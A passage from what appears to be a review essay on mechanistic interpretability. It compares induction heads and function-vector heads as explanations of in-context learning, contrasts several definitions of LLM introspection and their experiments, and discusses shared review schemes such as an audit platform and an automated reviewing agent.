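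Yin and Steinhardt found, as earlier studies had, that disabling induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads did. But heads' induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated, and in most models a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% of all heads. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy little more than disabling random ones in models with over 1 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they left the top induction heads intact. On the loss measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

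This result limits the 2022 claim but doesn't contradict the measurements behind it. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the apparent conflict to the difference between the two measures of in-context learning, which they could show because they applied both to the same heads.

Each kind of head mattered more on the measure that resembles the test used to select it. Researchers select function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot prompts, and induction heads by their attention on repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt selected and evaluated heads on separate tasks, which prevents a head from scoring well just because it specialises in one task, but each measure still resembles one of the selection tests.

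*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of copying by changing how a model learns. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters but left out of the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the text. Training therefore did little to encourage copying. By the end, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% below that of a model with ordinary training. In a comparison made early in training, leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

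They then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. In some tasks with few possible answers, the right answer may appear among the examples, so they also ran a version that excluded such examples.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary training | Reduced copying |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
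| No example shares the tested answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model lost accuracy in the second version, so part of its original score came from copying. On the loss measure, the ordinary model showed the familiar sudden rise and the other model got worse. But when Şahin and colleagues counted only positions where copying couldn't give the right token, the rise disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The loss measure therefore mostly tracks copying, which helps explain why induction heads mattered so much for it.

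The experiment also tested a conjecture by Yin and Steinhardt. They had seen that many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, and speculated that models learn induction first as a step toward function-vector heads. Function-vector heads still developed in the model with reduced copying, but that model also had some weak induction heads, so induction heads may still be necessary in a lesser role.

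Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary model with a "grown" one, which starts with few layers and duplicates them during training, and a "looped" one, which runs some of its layers twice. Disabling induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. Function-vector heads remained important.

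| Study | Method | Early-to-late loss measure | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Remove heads from small models | Falls | No test by removal |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Disable heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | Falls in models over 345 million parameters | Little more effect than random heads in models over 1 billion |
| Şahin and colleagues | Reduce copying during training | No sudden rise | Mostly intact when the task requires more than copying |

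Other researchers have extended the test to new settings. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling heads with high prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, substantially reduced in-context learning, while disabling random heads had little effect. Yin and Steinhardt's result is a reason to check whether those heads also have high function-vector scores. *Reading Without a Reader* measured in-context learning by the completion of copied sequences, which is close to the behavior that defines an induction head, but removing the top head still had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 models. In the models where removing it did matter, removing another component in the same layer could have as large an effect.

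### What the shared score can hide

The loss measure subtracts the loss at a later token from the loss at an earlier one, so a model can improve its score by getting worse at early tokens. Suppose one model has losses of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and another has losses of 3.5 and 2.9. The first model scores 0.4 and the second scores 0.6, although the second model's predictions are worse at both positions.

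A researcher who compares designs only by the difference in loss between early and late tokens could pick the worse predictor. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most of the other attention heads from small models raised this score. The looped model that Kapl and colleagues trained improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model did, but its predictions were still worse at the end of the text. Kapl and colleagues report the losses alongside the difference, so readers can see that the larger improvement didn't mean better prediction.

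Researchers sometimes keep using a measure's name after the evidence no longer supports it. Yin and Steinhardt recommended renaming the "in-context learning score" the "token-loss difference", and Şahin and colleagues adopted the new name. Kapl and colleagues still call it the "ICL-Score", even though they explain that it differs from few-shot learning.

The common test for induction heads probably helped to cause the progress. Lieberum could use it on models that its inventors hadn't trained. Yin and Steinhardt could trace the conflict to the measure of in-context learning because they had kept the test for the heads. The confusion lasted over in-context learning, which had no single agreed measure. But researchers also shared a software library that computes the induction score, and the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. We can't separate the effect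 of the definition from the effect of these tools by looking at the history of one concept.

### Three definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. Under it, a model's statement about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the statement.

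Comșa and Shanahan apply this definition of introspection to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this as introspection because the model can't read aloud and the description most likely imitates human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. At a low temperature, it answered "relatively low", saying that its responses had been consistent and focused. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the answer.

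Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The sleeper can then accurately report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues instead require "privileged access", which means that the process must reveal internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

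They repeated the temperature test on four newer models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models' estimates of their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' estimates of it, and no more accurate than chance.

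The second test also counts against introspection under the light definition, since reports that are right only as often as guesses aren't accurate. The shared task allowed one group to test the other's claim without the two needing to agree on a definition. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so the result doesn't show that the original answers were lucky guesses.

Privileged access is easier to refute than to establish, because establishing it requires a comparison with every process a third party might use. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define introspection as accurate beliefs about one's own "policy", meaning how the model responds to inputs. In one of their tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its answer without first reasoning in writing. Across their tasks, models tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models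 predicted it (p = 0.021). This finding doesn't contradict the temperature result, because a model's typical behaviour depends on its weights, while a user can change the temperature without altering them. The finding is evidence of privileged access relative to the models tested, but some other method that takes little computation might still do better.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria. (Jack Lindsey also led the study of rhyme planning in Claude.) A model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets all of them:

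1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
2. Grounding: the description would change if the state were different.
3. Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while reporting it, and doesn't simply turn the state into words.

The fourth criterion excludes cases like the following. If a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates neurons that make it say "love", the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because of the stimulation, without having registered anything about its own state.

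To test grounding, Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that it connected with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. With the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time.

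| | Light definition | Privileged access | Lindsey's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model infer its state from its own text? | Yes | Only if an outsider couldn't do as well | No |
| Correct report of temperature, inferred from a finished sentence | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Correct report of an injected concept, before writing about it | Counts | Depends on what an outsider could detect | Meets the first three criteria, but the fourth needs more evidence |

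The model's success in the last row might satisfy Lindsey's criteria but not the definition by Song and colleagues if a simple probe can detect injected vectors more reliably than the model reports them, and with less computation.

### A study that reused Lindsey's criteria

Zou, Sun and colleagues adopted all four criteria in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026) and designed a new task around them. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens. The researchers either inject a concept vector at one of them or leave the activations alone, and the model must answer with that token's label, or "none" if they injected nothing.

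The first three criteria shaped the design. The researchers know the right answer on every trial, so they can measure accuracy without asking another model to interpret the response. They test grounding by keeping the text the same and changing only the injection. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the injection from its own earlier text.

Zou and colleagues tested three open models with six sets of labels, such as digits in order or letters in random order. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

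| Model | Correct position after an injection, average | Correct "none" without an injection, average | Correct "none", worst set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

These results extend part of Lindsey's finding to models from three other developers. The models had to say where the injection was, but not which concept it contained. The table also shows a gap in the criteria, which set no minimum accuracy. With its worst set of labels, Llama reported an injection in 26 of 30 trials that had none. Someone who looked only at the positions it got right would have missed these false reports.

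The accuracy figures can't be compared with the 20% for Claude. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy for each model, then searched its English vocabulary for the 300 concepts whose injections the model located best. They tested on concepts from this group, using new sets of tokens. This selection makes sense for a study of how detection works, but the scores don't describe a typical concept.

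Selecting concepts for high accuracy also weakens one of Zou and colleagues' controls. They injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, and the models located at most 7% of them. The researchers conclude that the models aren't just detecting any large disturbance, but they didn't select the random vectors for high accuracy too. Comparing the best concepts with the best random vectors would be fairer.

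For the fourth criterion, the study looked for separate steps between the injection and the answer. It identified "gate" heads, which affect whether the model reports a position, and "router" heads, which affect which position it reports. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports, even when the router heads still carried information about the position. When the study gave the gate heads and router heads outputs from injections at different positions, the model named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

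This shows that the answer isn't a direct translation of the injected vector into a label. It is weaker evidence that the model represents a fact about its own state, since a simple alarm could also have one part that detects a fault and another that locates it. Zou and colleagues, like Lindsey, used this criterion without testing it directly, and they also call their evidence for it indirect, as Lindsey did.

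According to Zou and colleagues, Singh and colleagues argue that such reports are consistent with general anomaly detection and ask for evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if it meets the four criteria, but this answers the objection only for people who accept those criteria. Hahami and colleagues found that injections can make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. In response, a later experiment had the model choose among ten positions, which largely avoids this problem.

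The criteria clearly influenced this study, which matched parts of its task to them. But the study also adopted Lindsey's method of injecting concepts, and much of what it confirmed would be just as informative if described simply as "the model can locate a change to its activations".

### Common benchmarks and review schemes

Some researchers want shared standards for the whole field. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks perform the same mathematical operation. Researchers in a third study found both partly right, but said that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare.

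Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Users would propose guidelines, such as a test that every circuit should pass, and debate them using evidence from the posted experiments. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them. For induction heads, such a record could have listed the assumption that the loss measure correlates with few-shot accuracy, and someone might have tested it sooner.

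They compare the platform with the method leaderboards of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, created by Mueller and colleagues. A leaderboard makes methods comparable by holding the test fixed, but it also rewards researchers for improving the score in ways that may not improve the explanation. On the platform, researchers would be able to challenge the tests. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, partly because good practice is still unsettled and partly because a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Openness to revision also partly addresses the worry, raised by defenders of imprecise concepts, that an early definition will entrench the wrong idea. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and it depends on researchers doing work that currently brings them little credit.

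Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower form of review in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their AI system, MechEvalAgent, reads a study, runs its code and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new models or data. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

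The system agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers had identified and 51 others that they had missed. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the reviewers about 45% of the time. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each piece of research had only one reviewer, so the study doesn't show how often independent experts would agree with one another.

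More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a failure could be anything from a missing file to an unsupported conclusion, so this figure doesn't measure how many findings were false. Many failures came from missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, and the system counted a check as failed if any of its three runs failed it. In one project, a repeat analysis found overlapping circuits but a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66. The system reported the difference as a problem, which led to the discovery that the original analysis had used only some of the examples.

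Bai and colleagues also noticed that the system sometimes found more problems without the checklist, because it could explore other aspects of the research. They kept the checklist so they could compare results across projects and with human reviewers.

Rerunning the original code would probably not have uncovered the problem with induction heads. Outside researchers had already found the heads in other models, and the early-to-late improvement in loss was real. A rerun would have reproduced that improvement without testing the doubtful assumption that it is a guide to few-shot learning.
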